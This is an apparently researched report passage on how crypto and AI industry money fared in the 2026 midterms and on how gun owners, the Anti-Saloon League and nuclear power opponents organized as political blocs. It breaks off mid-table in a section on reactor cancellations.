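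Some of the money may have started out as a safe bet. South Carolina hadn't elected a Democratic senator since 1998, so the winner of the Republican runoff, in which AI groups also backed Graham, would normally have won the seat. By the fall, the industry was paying to defend a candidate whose opponent was using its support against her.

The table shows some of the races where crypto or AI committees spent the most or had the most at stake. The figures are from White and Stan.

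| Race | Committee money | What it was for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Senate | $64 million, crypto | Electing Jon Husted (R) over Brown (D) | Brown won |
| Nebraska Senate | $13.5 million, Fairshake | Defeating Dan Osborn (independent) | Pete Ricketts (R) won |
| Illinois Senate, primary | $10.3 million, crypto | Defeating Juliana Stratton (D) | Stratton won the primary and the seat |
| New York 12th, primary | $8.1 million, Leading the Future | Defeating Bores (D) | Lasher (D) won |
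| New York 12th, primary | About $15 million, Public First | Electing Bores | Lasher won |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1–4.8 million, AI | Electing Graham (R) | Andrews (D) won |
| Wisconsin 1st | $1.9 million, crypto | Re-electing Bryan Steil (R) | Mitchell Berman (D) won |
| Colorado 8th | $0.6 million, Public First | Defeating Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) won |

The industry's most expensive failure was in Ohio. It had claimed Brown's 2024 defeat as proof of its power, then spent over 50% more trying to stop his return. The Wisconsin result may have hurt it more in practice, because Steil chaired the House subcommittee that handles crypto. In Nebraska, Fairshake kept an ally on the Senate Banking Committee, although White notes that Osborn had also spoken well of crypto.

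### Is a 92 percent success rate impressive?

Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of the 93 races it spent on. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. About half of the $154.5 million it spent backed candidates who lost.

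White's totals come to 84 wins in 92 races, close enough to Fairshake's count for a simple test. A group that backed 74 certain winners and had even odds in the other 18 races would expect to win 83 of 92, or 90 percent, only one fewer than Fairshake won. The high success rate shows that Fairshake's strategists can recognize a safe seat, but it is almost no evidence of whether their money changes who wins.

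The comparison is a little unfair to Fairshake, because an industry might deliberately spend on candidates who are slightly behind, where money could do the most good. It also counts a $64 million loss the same as a cheap win, which makes the group's record look better. In White's wider count, which includes AI money, the losing side's share is higher still. The committees' side lost nine of the twelve competitive races settled by the morning after the election, and they had spent $74.7 million on losing campaigns and $28.3 million on winning ones.

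Crypto committees did better in competitive primaries and runoffs, where $30.8 million of their $48.5 million backed winners. This is what one would expect, because the candidates in a primary all belong to one party, many are little known, and voters have less information to help them choose. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising in general elections persuade almost nobody on average. They found clearer effects in primaries. The same $8 million may therefore be a much more serious threat to a legislator in a primary than in a general election.

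### How much was the Democratic wave?

Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* that Fairshake's network spent roughly $75 million supporting Republicans and $30 million supporting Democrats. It spent another $36 million opposing Democrats, some of it in Democratic primaries. A group that spent this way was bound to do badly in the close races of a strongly Democratic year. Democrats won a Senate seat in Kansas, which had last elected a Democratic senator in 1932.

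Public First's record supports this reading. Stan reported, from *Fortune*'s tally of the closest races, that most Republicans backed by either side of the AI fight lost. In the Republican primary for Alabama's 2nd District, Public First spent $960,000 on a candidate who then lost to the Democratic incumbent, Shomari Figures. It had more success in Colorado, where it opposed a Republican. If voters had been rewarding support for AI safeguards, the Republicans Public First backed should have done better than those Leading the Future backed, but there is little sign that they did.

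The wave weakens White's argument that voters rejected the industries' money, but it weakens the industry's account of 2024 even more. Brown lost against $40 million in 2024, a good Republican year, and won against $64 million in 2026, a good Democratic year. He faced different opponents, and data centers became a theme of the second campaign. Still, the national mood explains both results more easily than the money does, so Fairshake can't fairly blame the wave for 2026 while crediting its ads for 2024.

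Its spokesman, Geoff Vetter, presented the 2026 results as a victory in Nebraska and a warning to the new Congress. Lobbyists told Lang and Price that the losses had made them wonder whether the industry had backed the right candidates. Jaret Seiberg, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, expected the results to worsen the political environment for crypto. Stan reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

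### What can money do without committed voters?

Campaign money can frighten politicians who are still deciding what position to take. Kovacevich thinks the AI committees spend partly to warn other politicians that anyone who leads a push for regulation without the industry will become a target. White gave Michigan Public much the same explanation before the New York primary, since a single junior member of Congress would have little influence over AI law. This kind of success is hard to observe because it consists of bills that nobody introduces.

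But Leading the Future's original $100 million would have paid for only about twelve campaigns like the $8 million one against Bores, and the House has 435 members. The threat of such spending works only if many members think they could be among the twelve, and it weakens each time a target wins. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, refused to drop an AI transparency bill under pressure from the White House, criticized AI money in his campaign and won his race for the state senate in June, Axios reported.

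Funding friendly candidates is cheaper and may matter more for safety regulation. Sledge suggests that Leading the Future spent money on safe seats to win a few allies, because a few people who can stop regulation are sometimes as useful as people who can pass laws. Forty-one senators can block most legislation, as can one committee chair who never schedules a hearing. The industry also pays for access between elections. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia together spent $50.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025, which makes it even harder to attribute later votes in Congress to campaign spending.

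But candidates who receive this help are only weakly obligated to the industry. Crypto committees helped elect Figures in 2024 and spent more than $200,000 against him in 2026, and he won anyway. Because the ads avoid the industry's issues, the voters who elect the candidates it supports haven't asked for light regulation and won't notice if a candidate changes position. Gober's supporters chose him as a MAGA warrior, so if he later voted for mandatory testing of AI models, only his donors would be likely to object.

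Campaign money can also get politicians to take up an issue, as it did when two successive Congresses considered the crypto industry's bills. The AI industry's spending may have mainly helped its opponents. Cooper Teboe, a Democratic strategist, told The Information that after the Bores race every candidate would have to say where they stood on AI. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue it tracked but still ranked 29th of 39.

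The committees have money left for another attempt. Leading the Future finished the midterms with just over $20 million and the crypto committees with about $90 million. Democratic leaders in the next Congress have less reason to fear the committees than they did in 2024, but many members of both parties accepted their help in safe seats and would like it again.

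## How did gun owners become a lasting voting bloc, and could people who care about AI do the same?

Gun owners became a lasting voting bloc largely because the National Rifle Association (NRA) taught them to see themselves as a group long before it made politics its main focus. People who care about AI could copy only parts of this. Those who want to restrict AI have a stronger fear of loss, those who want open access have a better legal claim, and neither group has anything like the NRA's clubs.

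The NRA relied much less on money than the crypto and AI committees do, and politicians worried more about its members than its spending. Its largest outlay in one period was on the 2010 Pennsylvania Senate race, where it accounted for less than 3 percent of all spending, according to Outside the Beltway's *Further Thoughts On Gun Control And Voter Intensity*.

### A shooting club that turned to politics

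Two former Union officers started the NRA in 1871 to teach marksmanship because they were dismayed by how badly Civil War recruits had shot. It remained mainly a sporting organization for most of the next century and had close ties to the government, which sold its members 200,000 rifles at cost between the world wars, according to Bunk. GBH's *The NRA wasn't always against gun restrictions* (2017) recounts that the organization worked with Congress on the gun laws of 1934 and 1938. The NRA had, however, campaigned against an early proposal to require a permit to buy a pistol.

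The political scientist Matthew Lacombe, whose book *Firepower* (2021) traces this history, argues that the NRA's sporting activities and publications made its political power possible. He analyzed 422 editorials about gun control from its magazine, *American Rifleman*, published between 1930 and 2008, and more than 3,200 letters to four newspapers. According to Northwestern IPR's *The Political Weaponization of Gun Owners*, about 80 percent of the editorials promoted a shared identity. They described gun owners as "law-abiding" and "patriotic", and people who wanted gun control as "fanatic" or "hysterical".

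In Good Authority's *This is how the NRA politically weaponized its membership* (2017), Lacombe wrote that nearly two-thirds of the pro-gun letters used the same kind of language and that their themes changed as the editorials did. Supporters of gun control rarely wrote as members of any group. This doesn't prove that the magazine created the identity, because the NRA borrowed from rural life and military service, as Lacombe acknowledges, and newspaper editors chose which letters to print.

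The NRA could also spread the identity in person, since more than a million people a year take part in its firearms programs. Many come for practical reasons. A former secretary of an NRA-affiliated club in Cincinnati told Time's *Leading the Call to Arms* that people interested in guns join a gun club just as people interested in cars join a car club. Lacombe and Howat found that contact with the NRA and gun-related social activities predicted how strongly people identified as gun owners. That identity predicted how ready they were to act against regulation, whether or not they owned a gun. The clubs also offered members training and competitions that outsiders didn't get, which helped with Olson's problem of getting people to contribute to a common cause.

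The NRA's members, rather than its leaders, turned it into a full-time political organization. The NRA supported the Gun Control Act of 1968 but blocked a national gun registry and a licensing requirement for people who carry guns, according to The Week's *The surprising history of the NRA*. Some members thought their leaders had conceded too much. They grew angrier in 1971, when federal agents shot and paralyzed an NRA member during a raid on his home in Maryland. In 1975 the NRA set up a lobbying arm under Harlon Carter, a former head of the Border Patrol. The leaders fired most of his staff a year later and planned to move the headquarters from Washington to Colorado.

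About 1,100 voting members attended the annual meeting in Cincinnati in May 1977. In an all-night session, Carter's supporters ousted the executives who favored the move (American Rifleman, *Cincinnati '77*, 2019). The NRA then had roughly a million members, so about one in a thousand was enough to change its direction.

Under Harlon Carter, the NRA opposed all gun control, and in 1980 it endorsed a presidential candidate, Ronald Reagan, for the first time. It also graded legislators from A to F, and these grades were simple enough to spread in the way Converse described. GBH reported that even the difference between an A and an A+ can matter in Republican primaries.

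### How much more active are gun owners?

Gun owners and people who favor gun rights have been more likely than others to give money and contact officials, but the gap in single-issue voting is less consistent. The figures below on money and contact come from Pew Research Center (2013) and a 2017 Pew survey that Oliphant and Gramlich describe. The voting figures come from Gallup's *Quarter of U.S. Voters Say Candidate Must Share View on Guns*, Gallup (2017) and PRRI's *Who Thinks Their Freedoms to Buy or Own a Gun Are Restricted*.

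| What people reported | Year | More pro-gun group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave money to a group active on gun policy | 2013 | 23% of those who prioritize gun rights | 5% of those who prioritize gun control |
| Gave money to a group active on gun policy | 2017 | 28% of gun owners | 10% of non-owners |
| Ever contacted an official about guns | 2017 | 21% of gun owners | 12% of non-owners |
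| Ever contacted an official about guns | 2017 | 22% of those who want looser laws | 15% of those who want stricter laws |
| Would vote only for a candidate who shares their views on guns | 2000 | 13% of gun owners | 10% of non-owners |
| Same | 2015 | 40% of those who want looser laws | 21% of those who want stricter laws |
| Same | 2017 | 30% of gun owners | 20% of non-owners |
| Same | 2023 | 41% of Republicans | 40% of Democrats |

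NRA members account for much of the gap between gun owners and non-owners in contacting officials. Pacific Standard's *These Charts Help Explain NRA Politics* reports Pew figures showing that about 46 percent of gun owners in the NRA had contacted an official, compared with 15 percent of other owners. The rate for those other owners was only 3 points higher than for non-owners, so owning a gun without joining the NRA goes with little extra activity. The NRA may have turned owners into activists, or activists may have joined the NRA. Both probably happened, but these figures can't show how much each contributed.

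Gun owners' higher rate of contacting officials also doesn't mean they outnumbered non-owners among those who did. If about three in ten adults own a gun, Oliphant and Gramlich's figures imply that non-owners made up more than half of the people who had ever contacted an official about guns. Some of those non-owners no doubt favored gun rights. The survey also counted people rather than contacts, so someone who phones every month counts the same as someone who wrote once.

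In 2000, gun owners were barely more likely than other voters to say they would vote on guns alone. Yet Bouton and colleagues found that Democratic senators moved toward gun rights before elections during a period that includes 2000. Politicians may therefore have responded less to the number of self-described single-issue voters than to the NRA's ability to reach and direct them. If so, a poll in which 3 percent of Americans said they would vote only on AI would not by itself give politicians much reason to worry.

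The gap may have narrowed since the 2013 debate. McElwee's *No, gun owners aren't more politically organized* (2018) called the idea that gun owners are more passionate a myth. The political scientist Kristin Goss found that men who favored gun rights were the most active group after the Sandy Hook shooting, but The Trace cautioned that a later study might find otherwise.

### Why did background checks fail in 2013?

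Intensity explains only part of the 2013 Senate vote on background checks, a standard example of an intense minority beating a majority. Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, proposed requiring the checks for sales at gun shows and online. On April 17, 54 senators voted for the measure and 46 against, six votes short of the 60 it needed. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 97* lists 41 of the 45 Republicans and five Democrats as voting no. One of the five, majority leader Harry Reid, supported the measure and voted no only to keep the right to bring it back.

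The other four Democrats came from Alaska, Arkansas, Montana and North Dakota. Bouton and colleagues' theory applies best to them, but the measure would still have had only 59 votes if all four and Reid had voted yes.

One of the four, Heidi Heitkamp of North Dakota, also fits the theory badly. She had just won a six-year term, and Anchorage Daily News' *After Sandy Hook, they voted no* (2023) reports her view that votes for gun control were likely to upset a majority of her constituents. If she judged her state correctly, she was following a local majority rather than yielding to a minority. Many Republican senators may have been doing the same. Local News Matters' *Why gun control laws don't pass Congress despite public outrage* (2022) reports that even in 2020, only 24 percent of people who voted for a Republican House candidate wanted to make guns harder to buy. Other Republicans may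 have feared gun owners in their primaries, but we can't tell from the vote which senators were afraid and which agreed with gun owners.

The Senate's rules explain more of the measure's defeat. It would have passed under a simple-majority rule, and the senators who opposed it represented only 37 percent of Americans, according to Roll Call's *How 37 Percent of the Nation Still Rules in 100-Member Senate* (2013). Senators from the 20 least populous states, which had a tenth of the population, cast 23 of the no votes, while those from the 20 most populous cast 27 yes votes, according to Texas Public Radio (2013). If small-state senators had split the way large-state senators did, the measure would have gained about ten votes and passed.

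However, state size was not the main reason those senators voted no. All eight senators from Delaware, Hawaii, Rhode Island and Vermont, which are also small, voted yes. Many of the small states whose senators voted no are rural and have a lot of gun owners, and those senators would probably have voted no even if their states were larger. Passing the Senate might not have been enough anyway, since Republicans controlled the House.

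Polls on background checks also overstated how many people wanted this particular bill. Ninety-one percent told Gallup in January 2013 that they would vote for a law requiring checks on all gun sales, and 83 percent did in April. But in Gallup's *Americans Wanted Gun Background Checks to Pass Senate* (2013), only 65 percent said the Senate should have passed the measure. In Pew Research Center's *Mixed Reactions to Senate Gun Vote* (2013), 47 percent were angry or disappointed about the defeat and 39 percent were happy or relieved. In the 16 states where both senators had voted no, 46 percent welcomed the defeat and 37 percent regretted it.

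Later ballot measures on background checks for guns and ammunition also received a smaller share of the vote than a statistical model predicted from national polls, according to figures listed by FAIR, a media watchdog.

| State and year | Predicted support | Actual vote |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2014 | 81% | 59% |
| California, 2016 | 91% | 63% |
| Nevada, 2016 | 86% | 50% |
| Maine, 2016 | 83% | 48% |

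FAIR thought the predictions implausibly high. The Democratic pollster Mark Mellman also defended issue polls, arguing that ballot measures are a poor guide to public opinion. In *Polls vs. initiative results*, he recalled testing different wordings of the same gun measure and finding that support varied by 25 points. Opponents also look for flaws in a measure, real or invented, and try to make the vote a test of identity. In Nevada they claimed that lending a gun to a niece on a hunting trip would become a crime, although the measure explicitly allowed it.

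Mellman is probably right that people like the idea of background checks more than these results suggest. But bills in Congress also have complicated wording and face hostile campaigns, so the ballot results may be a better guide than polls to the support a politician can count on. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 78 percent preferred AI safety standards to no regulation, but that support might shrink in the same way once people had a real bill to judge.

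### What did gun owners win besides defeated bills?

The gun lobby also won four lasting changes in federal law, three of which limit what the government or the public can learn about guns. The Firearm Owners Protection Act of 1986 barred the federal government from creating a registry of guns, their owners or sales. Its supporters forced the bill out of a hostile House committee with a petition signed by a majority of members. The act also banned civilians from buying newly made machine guns, which its supporters didn't want.

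In 1996 Congress added a sentence to a spending bill that barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from using its injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". The sentence, known as the Dickey Amendment, did not prohibit research. But Congress also cut $2.6 million from the agency's budget, the amount the CDC had spent on firearm injury research the year before, and the agency largely stopped funding such work. Congress did not set aside money for this research again until the end of 2019.

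The Tiahrt Amendment, first passed in 2003, restricted the release of trace data, which show where guns recovered by police were first sold. Researchers and city governments had used the data to identify dealers who sold unusually many guns that later turned up in crimes. In 2005, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act shielded gun makers and dealers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. Dozens of cities and counties had filed such suits since the late 1990s. The law has exceptions, and in 2022 families of Sandy Hook victims used the one for unlawful marketing to reach a $73 million settlement with the rifle maker's insurers.

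These laws help explain why the bloc's influence lasted. Without a registry, trace data or federally funded research, gun control advocates had less evidence for their next proposal. Most voters never heard about the 1996 and 2003 limits, which were clauses in spending bills, but gun owners did because the NRA told them.

The liability shield mainly benefited gun companies, but many gun owners saw it as a defense of their own rights. AI developers would probably like similar protection from lawsuits. So far they have super PACs to push for it, but no comparable voting bloc.

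### How the other side organized

In *Disarmed* (2006), Goss asks why the United States had no mass movement for gun control even though many people wanted it. She attributes this partly to advocates' strategy. They relied on experts and lobbyists in Washington and sought ambitious national laws, when smaller local campaigns would have given ordinary supporters something to do. They also lacked wealthy patrons and tended to present gun violence as a general social problem rather than a danger to their supporters' own families. Goss, as quoted in ProMarket, describes gun owners as a "highly motivated, intense minority" facing a "relatively apathetic majority".

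The day after the Sandy Hook shooting, Shannon Watts started a Facebook group that became Moms Demand Action. It built chapters in every state, and volunteers in red shirts began attending legislative hearings. It then merged with a mayors' group that Michael Bloomberg had co-founded, and the two became Everytown for Gun Safety, to which he pledged $50 million in 2014. The movement now had the local organizing and the patron that Goss thought earlier campaigns lacked. It also appealed to people as mothers, an identity they already had.

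In June 2022, Congress passed the first major federal gun law in nearly thirty years, after mass shootings at a supermarket in Buffalo and an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. The law required closer checks on buyers under 21 and funded state crisis programs. It passed the Senate by 65 to 33 and the House by 234 to 193, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Understanding the New Gun Policy Collision*. McDermott and Jones (2022) think evidence of support among Republican voters helped persuade the 15 Republican senators who backed it. Those senators also had some protection from voters, since four were retiring and only two faced an election that year.

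Pew Research Center (2022) found that in July, 32 percent of adults strongly approved of the law and 11 percent strongly disapproved. At least on this law, supporters of gun control had become the larger group with strong views. But as McDermott and Jones point out, the law was far weaker than most of the public wanted, and it didn't require background checks for all sales. On the day the Senate passed the law, the Supreme Court struck down New York's limits on carrying handguns in public.

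The NRA itself has declined. It filed for bankruptcy in 2021 while New York's attorney general was suing to dissolve it, but a judge dismissed the bankruptcy case. In 2024 a jury found that its longtime leader, Wayne LaPierre, had misspent millions of dollars of the group's money, and the NRA spent about $33 million more than it took in that year.

Lacombe (2021), in *A Culmination and a Crossroads*, traces some of the NRA's troubles to its own success. An organization that mobilizes people by warning of threats has a problem when it keeps winning, and the NRA responded by broadening its warnings to include the media, "elites" and the left. That tied it more closely to the Republican Party but made it less attractive to the many new gun buyers of 2020, some of whom were Democrats.

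Gun-rights supporters disagree with outsiders about what this means. In October 2026, Knighton worried in *We're Losing the Fundraising War* (2026) that a fundraising gap would prevent future victories for the movement. But after the midterms, he attributed the results to the cost of living in *No, Midterms Don't Signal Waning Influence for 'Gun Lobby'* (2026). The national swing toward Democrats makes it hard to tell whether gun control helped or hurt any candidate. Either way, gun owners no longer depend entirely on the NRA, because the Republican Party and the Supreme Court now defend much of what the NRA won.

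### Could either side of the AI dispute do the same?

Five advantages helped gun owners remain a voting bloc: an object they own, an identity, local clubs, a constitutional claim and a recurring fear of loss. The table shows how far each side of the AI dispute shares these advantages.

| Advantage | Restriction side | Open-access side |
|---|---|---|
| Owned object | Homes and creative work that AI may threaten | Downloaded models and the computers that run them |
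| Identity | Existing ones, such as parent, nurse or artist | Developer or hobbyist, but little among ordinary users |
| Local clubs | A few new groups, plus unions and churches | Informal meetups and online forums |
| Constitutional claim | Weak | Free speech, backed by some state laws |
| Recurring fear of loss | Strong | Weak while regulation stays light |

Owning an AI model gives people less to defend than owning a gun. No company can withdraw a downloaded open-weight model, but it falls behind newer ones within months and most users are happy to replace it, whereas a rifle can last for generations. Users would instead fear losing the supply of new models, as in the fight over California's SB 1047. People who want AI restricted also have property to protect, and neighbors of proposed data centers have defended their homes more effectively than anyone has defended access to a chatbot.

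People who want to restrict AI don't need to invent an identity. Moms Demand Action, a gun control group, began with one that millions of people already had. Similarly, a parent or a nurse has a reason to care about AI even without an interest in technology. But these identities also pull people toward other causes. Gun ownership became tied to being a Republican, which strengthened the bloc but made its members less likely to cross party lines. The same could happen to opponents of AI if most of their organizations come from the left.

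The NRA's members usually joined to shoot and encountered politics later. PauseAI asks people to start with politics, which limits recruitment to those already worried about AI. If Lacombe is right about the value of clubs, a group that taught parents to manage chatbots or helped workers respond to automation could reach many more people. Hobbyists who run AI models at home and teach one another are closer to the NRA of the 1920s. But their main gathering place, Hugging Face, is a company, so its users can't vote out its leaders as NRA members did in Cincinnati. Someone would first have to build an association for them to join.

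The idea of an individual right to own a gun inspired gun owners long before the Supreme Court recognized that right in *District of Columbia v. Heller* in 2008, three decades after the Cincinnati meeting. The open-access side could also benefit from a constitutional claim before it wins in court. Its best argument is that publishing a model is a form of speech. Encryption researchers made that argument about source code in the 1990s and persuaded a federal appeals panel, although the court later withdrew the opinion. Right-to-compute laws give the open-access side another slogan.

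Restricting AI is harder to defend as a constitutional right, because the Constitution mostly limits governments, not companies. The right of towns and states to govern themselves has wide appeal, but it is a weak argument in court when Congress overrides state law.

People who fear losing something mostly oppose regulation in the gun debate, but many in the AI debate want it because they fear for their jobs, children, neighborhoods or lives. New models, layoffs and construction projects could renew those fears without help from an advocacy group. But the fears may fade as people get used to AI, or if the predicted job losses don't happen.

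Gun owners' fears have lasted partly because the NRA keeps reviving them. *The NRA's Post-Election Warning Raises a Much Bigger Question* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the NRA was already warning of new threats the morning after the 2026 election. The open-access side of the AI debate has had less to warn about, but that could change if the restriction side wins a sweeping law. Lacombe notes that the NRA thrived after the Gun Control Act of 1968, and again after the Brady Law on background checks and the assault weapons ban of the early 1990s, because it could cite these laws as proof that gun owners were in danger.

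Neither side of the AI dispute is likely to build a comparable bloc quickly. The NRA ran shooting programs for about a century before the Cincinnati meeting. Moms Demand Action moved much faster, but nearly ten years passed between Watts's Facebook group and the 2022 law, even with Bloomberg's money and widespread public sympathy. At that pace, a movement that began in 2023 would help win its first major federal law in about 2032.

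## What did earlier campaigns for restriction achieve?

The Anti-Saloon League won a national ban on alcohol by defeating politicians who opposed it, but the ban lasted less than fourteen years. Opponents of nuclear power lost their best-known statewide vote by two to one and never became a voting bloc that politicians feared. They still helped make reactors slower and more expensive to build, although weak demand and high interest rates probably did more to end construction. Both campaigns sought government restrictions on an industry, which most Americans now want for AI, whereas gun owners organized mainly to stop regulation.

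### How the Anti-Saloon League disciplined both parties

Americans had campaigned against alcohol since the 1820s without winning a national ban. By the 1890s the largest women's group in the movement was also promoting vegetarianism, and the small Prohibition Party had a policy on post offices. The Anti-Saloon League, which the Rev. Howard Russell founded in Ohio in 1893, judged politicians only by whether they would vote against liquor. According to Humanities' *Going Dry* (2011), it ran no candidates of its own and ignored politicians' party and drinking habits.

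Tens of thousands of churches gave the Anti-Saloon League money and an audience every Sunday. Like the NRA's shooting clubs, the churches already brought people together for another purpose.

Wayne Wheeler, who ran the Anti-Saloon League's campaigns in Ohio and later in Washington, told the journalist Lincoln Steffens, "I do it the way the bosses do it, with minorities." A minority that would lose a referendum on alcohol could still decide a close race between candidates. Smithsonian magazine's *Wayne B. Wheeler*, an extract from a history by Daniel Okrent, gives the example of a candidate with 45 percent support who wins once the League's voters back him.

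The League opposed 70 sitting Ohio legislators from both parties, nearly half of the legislature, and defeated them all. Choosing opponents who were going to lose anyway can produce a perfect record, much as Fairshake achieved its high success rate by backing safe winners, but few legislatures have 70 members who are already likely to lose.

In 1905 Wheeler turned on the Republican governor, Myron Herrick, who had insisted on changes to a bill that let communities ban saloons. The League held more than 300 rallies against him. Just before the election, Wheeler obtained a confidential letter in which the brewers' association asked its members to support Herrick, and sent thousands of copies to churches. Herrick lost, while every other Republican on the statewide ticket won.

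This is better evidence of single-issue voting than the 2026 midterms, because a swing against Republicans would have hurt the whole ticket. It isn't conclusive, since Herrick owed his career to a party boss and some voters may have been voting against the party machine.

### From dry towns to a constitutional amendment

The League began with "local option" laws, which let residents vote to ban alcohol sales in their own town or county. By 1913 nearly half the area of the United States was dry, though the big cities mostly weren't.

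Liquor shipped from elsewhere weakened local and state bans. Woodward-Burns (2025), in *Rail Liquor*, attributes the push for a national ban partly to railroads, which carried liquor from Midwestern breweries and distilleries into dry states. Congress had tried to let those states block the shipments, but an 1898 court ruling left a loophole. The political scientist Peter Odegard explained in *Pressure Politics* (1928) that sellers could get around a state's law by signing a contract of sale before shipping the liquor.

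Two changes in 1913 made a national ban more realistic. Congress outlawed liquor shipments into dry states, overriding a presidential veto. It also introduced an income tax, which could replace the liquor taxes that had supplied up to 40 percent of federal revenue. The League then called for a constitutional amendment.

The House voted 197 to 190 for a national prohibition amendment in December 1914, well short of the two-thirds it needed. By the end of 1917 the Anti-Saloon League had the votes. Ley and Clayton report in *Constitutional Choices* that 69 percent of House members in each party voted yes. They argue that this division within both parties gave the League much of its power. Elections were close and unstable, and neither party could take a clear position without offending some of its own supporters. An amendment let party leaders pass the question to the states.

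The First World War also helped the campaign for prohibition. The League said that giving up alcohol would save grain for food, and it attacked brewers with German names as enemies of the country. According to Humanities, national prohibition would probably have failed if the United States had not entered the war. The states ratified the Eighteenth Amendment in 394 days.

Historians disagree about whether an intense minority imposed Prohibition on everyone else. Woodward-Burns describes it as contrary to voters' preferences. But in a study presented in Broadstreet's *Prohibition, Parties, and Representation*, Olson and Snyder compared legislators' votes on alcohol with local referendum results. They found that representatives of districts that favored prohibition were more likely to vote for it, in the one-party South as well as the North.

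Both accounts could be right. Rural areas had more seats than their populations justified, so most legislators could follow local opinion while the country as a whole disagreed. The League would then have needed to frighten only the legislators from more evenly divided districts.

### Why the ban was repealed

Drinking fell at first under Prohibition, but illegal sellers soon supplied the cities. The Volstead Act, which enforced the Eighteenth Amendment, covered beer and wine as well as spirits and was stricter than many supporters had expected.

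Milder options than prohibition had been available. *Constitutional Blemishes* (Schrad, 2007) describes a system from Gothenburg, Sweden, in which a local trust sold alcohol and spent the profits on public projects. An American research committee that studied the question between 1893 and 1905 recommended something similar and predicted that prohibition would lead to evasion and corruption. But committed prohibitionists saw any legal sale as a compromise with evil, and their view won.

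The campaign also made lasting enemies. Odegard documented its religious intolerance, and its leaders' remarks about Catholics and immigrants convinced many city-dwellers that the law was aimed at them. By 1920 most Americans lived in cities and towns.

Enforcement of Prohibition was weak, partly because the amendment divided it between the federal government and the states. Rorabaugh (1996), in *Reexamining the Prohibition Amendment*, a review of Richard Hamm's legal history, calls this arrangement unworkable. Ley and Clayton's *Constitutional Choices* (2018) adds that many members of Congress lost interest in the ban once civil service rules stopped them from handing out jobs as prohibition agents.

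The Depression then cut income tax revenue, and Franklin Roosevelt promised in 1932 that legal beer alone would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars. By then, opponents of Prohibition had formed their own single-issue groups. To keep Southern legislatures from blocking repeal, they arranged for specially elected state conventions to decide on it, and the Twenty-First Amendment took effect in December 1933.

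The League's skill and its mistakes can't fully explain these events. Schrad notes that nine other countries had adopted prohibition by 1920 and that all of them had repealed it by 1932. Still, the League's method had a weakness, because it could make a reluctant legislator vote for a ban but not fund enforcement or defend the ban once most voters had turned against it.

### How Proposition 15 lost and California still stopped building

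Proposition 15, on California's June 1976 ballot, would have barred new nuclear plants unless operators accepted full liability for accidents, which federal law capped at $560 million, and two-thirds of the legislature found the safety systems and waste storage effective. If these conditions were not met, existing plants would have had to cut their output and eventually close. Supporters called the measure a safety law, while opponents called it a disguised ban.

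California voters rejected Proposition 15 by 67.5 percent to 32.5 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 15, Nuclear Power Plant Initiative (June 1976)*. Opponents had $7 million to spend and supporters had $1 million, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976). The utility Pacific Gas and Electric concluded in *California's Proposition 15* that voters had found the measure too drastic. The utility had campaigned against the measure, but its explanation fits the finding in RAND's *Evaluating nuclear power* that two-thirds of the public supported continued nuclear development through 1978.

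*Evaluating nuclear power* (Hensler and Hensler, 1979), the summary of the same research, reports a survey of more than 1,000 adults about the vote. Most knew very little about nuclear plants. Their opinions were most closely tied to whether they believed radioactive waste would harm future generations. Opposition was not strongly linked to social background or a wider ideology, so like concern about AI today, it didn't belong naturally to one party.

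Six days before the vote, the legislature passed three milder laws. One barred new plants until the federal government had a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste, but exempted existing plants and those well under construction. Environmental Law Reporter suggested that these laws may have persuaded undecided voters that the initiative was unnecessary. Similarly, voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred safety standards to a ban.

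The milder law tied new nuclear plants in California to permanent disposal of high-level waste. The federal government has never opened a permanent disposal site, and no utility has begun a new plant in the state since the law passed. Courts had ruled that only the federal government could regulate radiation safety at reactors, but in 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the law because California had justified it on economic grounds. Opponents of nuclear power lost the election but got much of what they wanted, because legislators had offered a compromise to keep their measure from passing.

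### What delay could do

Opponents of nuclear power elsewhere worked mainly through licensing hearings and lawsuits. In 1971 a federal appeals court made regulators examine the environmental effects of each plant. Vermont required legislative approval for any new reactor, and Oregon set up a council with its own safety standards. None of these steps required a majority of voters to oppose nuclear power.

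Cohen (1979) studied federal licensing cases from 1966 on and found that groups challenging licenses couldn't force major changes in a plant's design. Some types of challenge did cause long delays, which raised costs by up to 10 percent.

The cost of delay depended on interest rates. If a utility had already borrowed $1 billion, a lawsuit that caused a year's delay would add $60 million in interest at 6 percent and $180 million at 18 percent. Environmental Law Reporter (1981) put the cost of delay at up to half a million dollars a day when rates were between 15 and 20 percent.

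Supporters of nuclear power blamed the legal process for delays. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear Siting and Licensing Act (H.R. 11704 -S.2775)*, regulation accounted for the overwhelming majority of the 12 to 15 years needed to complete a plant, while Canada could build a reactor in six. But bills to limit intervenors' rights failed, and Environmental Law Reporter suggested this was partly because they ignored construction problems, supply shortages and slow officials.

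### Did Three Mile Island end reactor construction?

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but the industry had assured people that such an accident couldn't happen. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that the accident turned the public against nuclear energy and halted the growth of the American reactor fleet.

The timing casts doubt on the second claim. Hultman and Koomey calculated in *Three Mile Island* (2013) that 40 percent of US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. In a 2011 analysis on Koomey's website, they reported that every reactor ordered after 1973 was eventually canceled. The table combines their figures with the lead times in the Congressional Budget Office's *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (1979).

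| Measure | Before the slowdown | During it |
|---|---|---|
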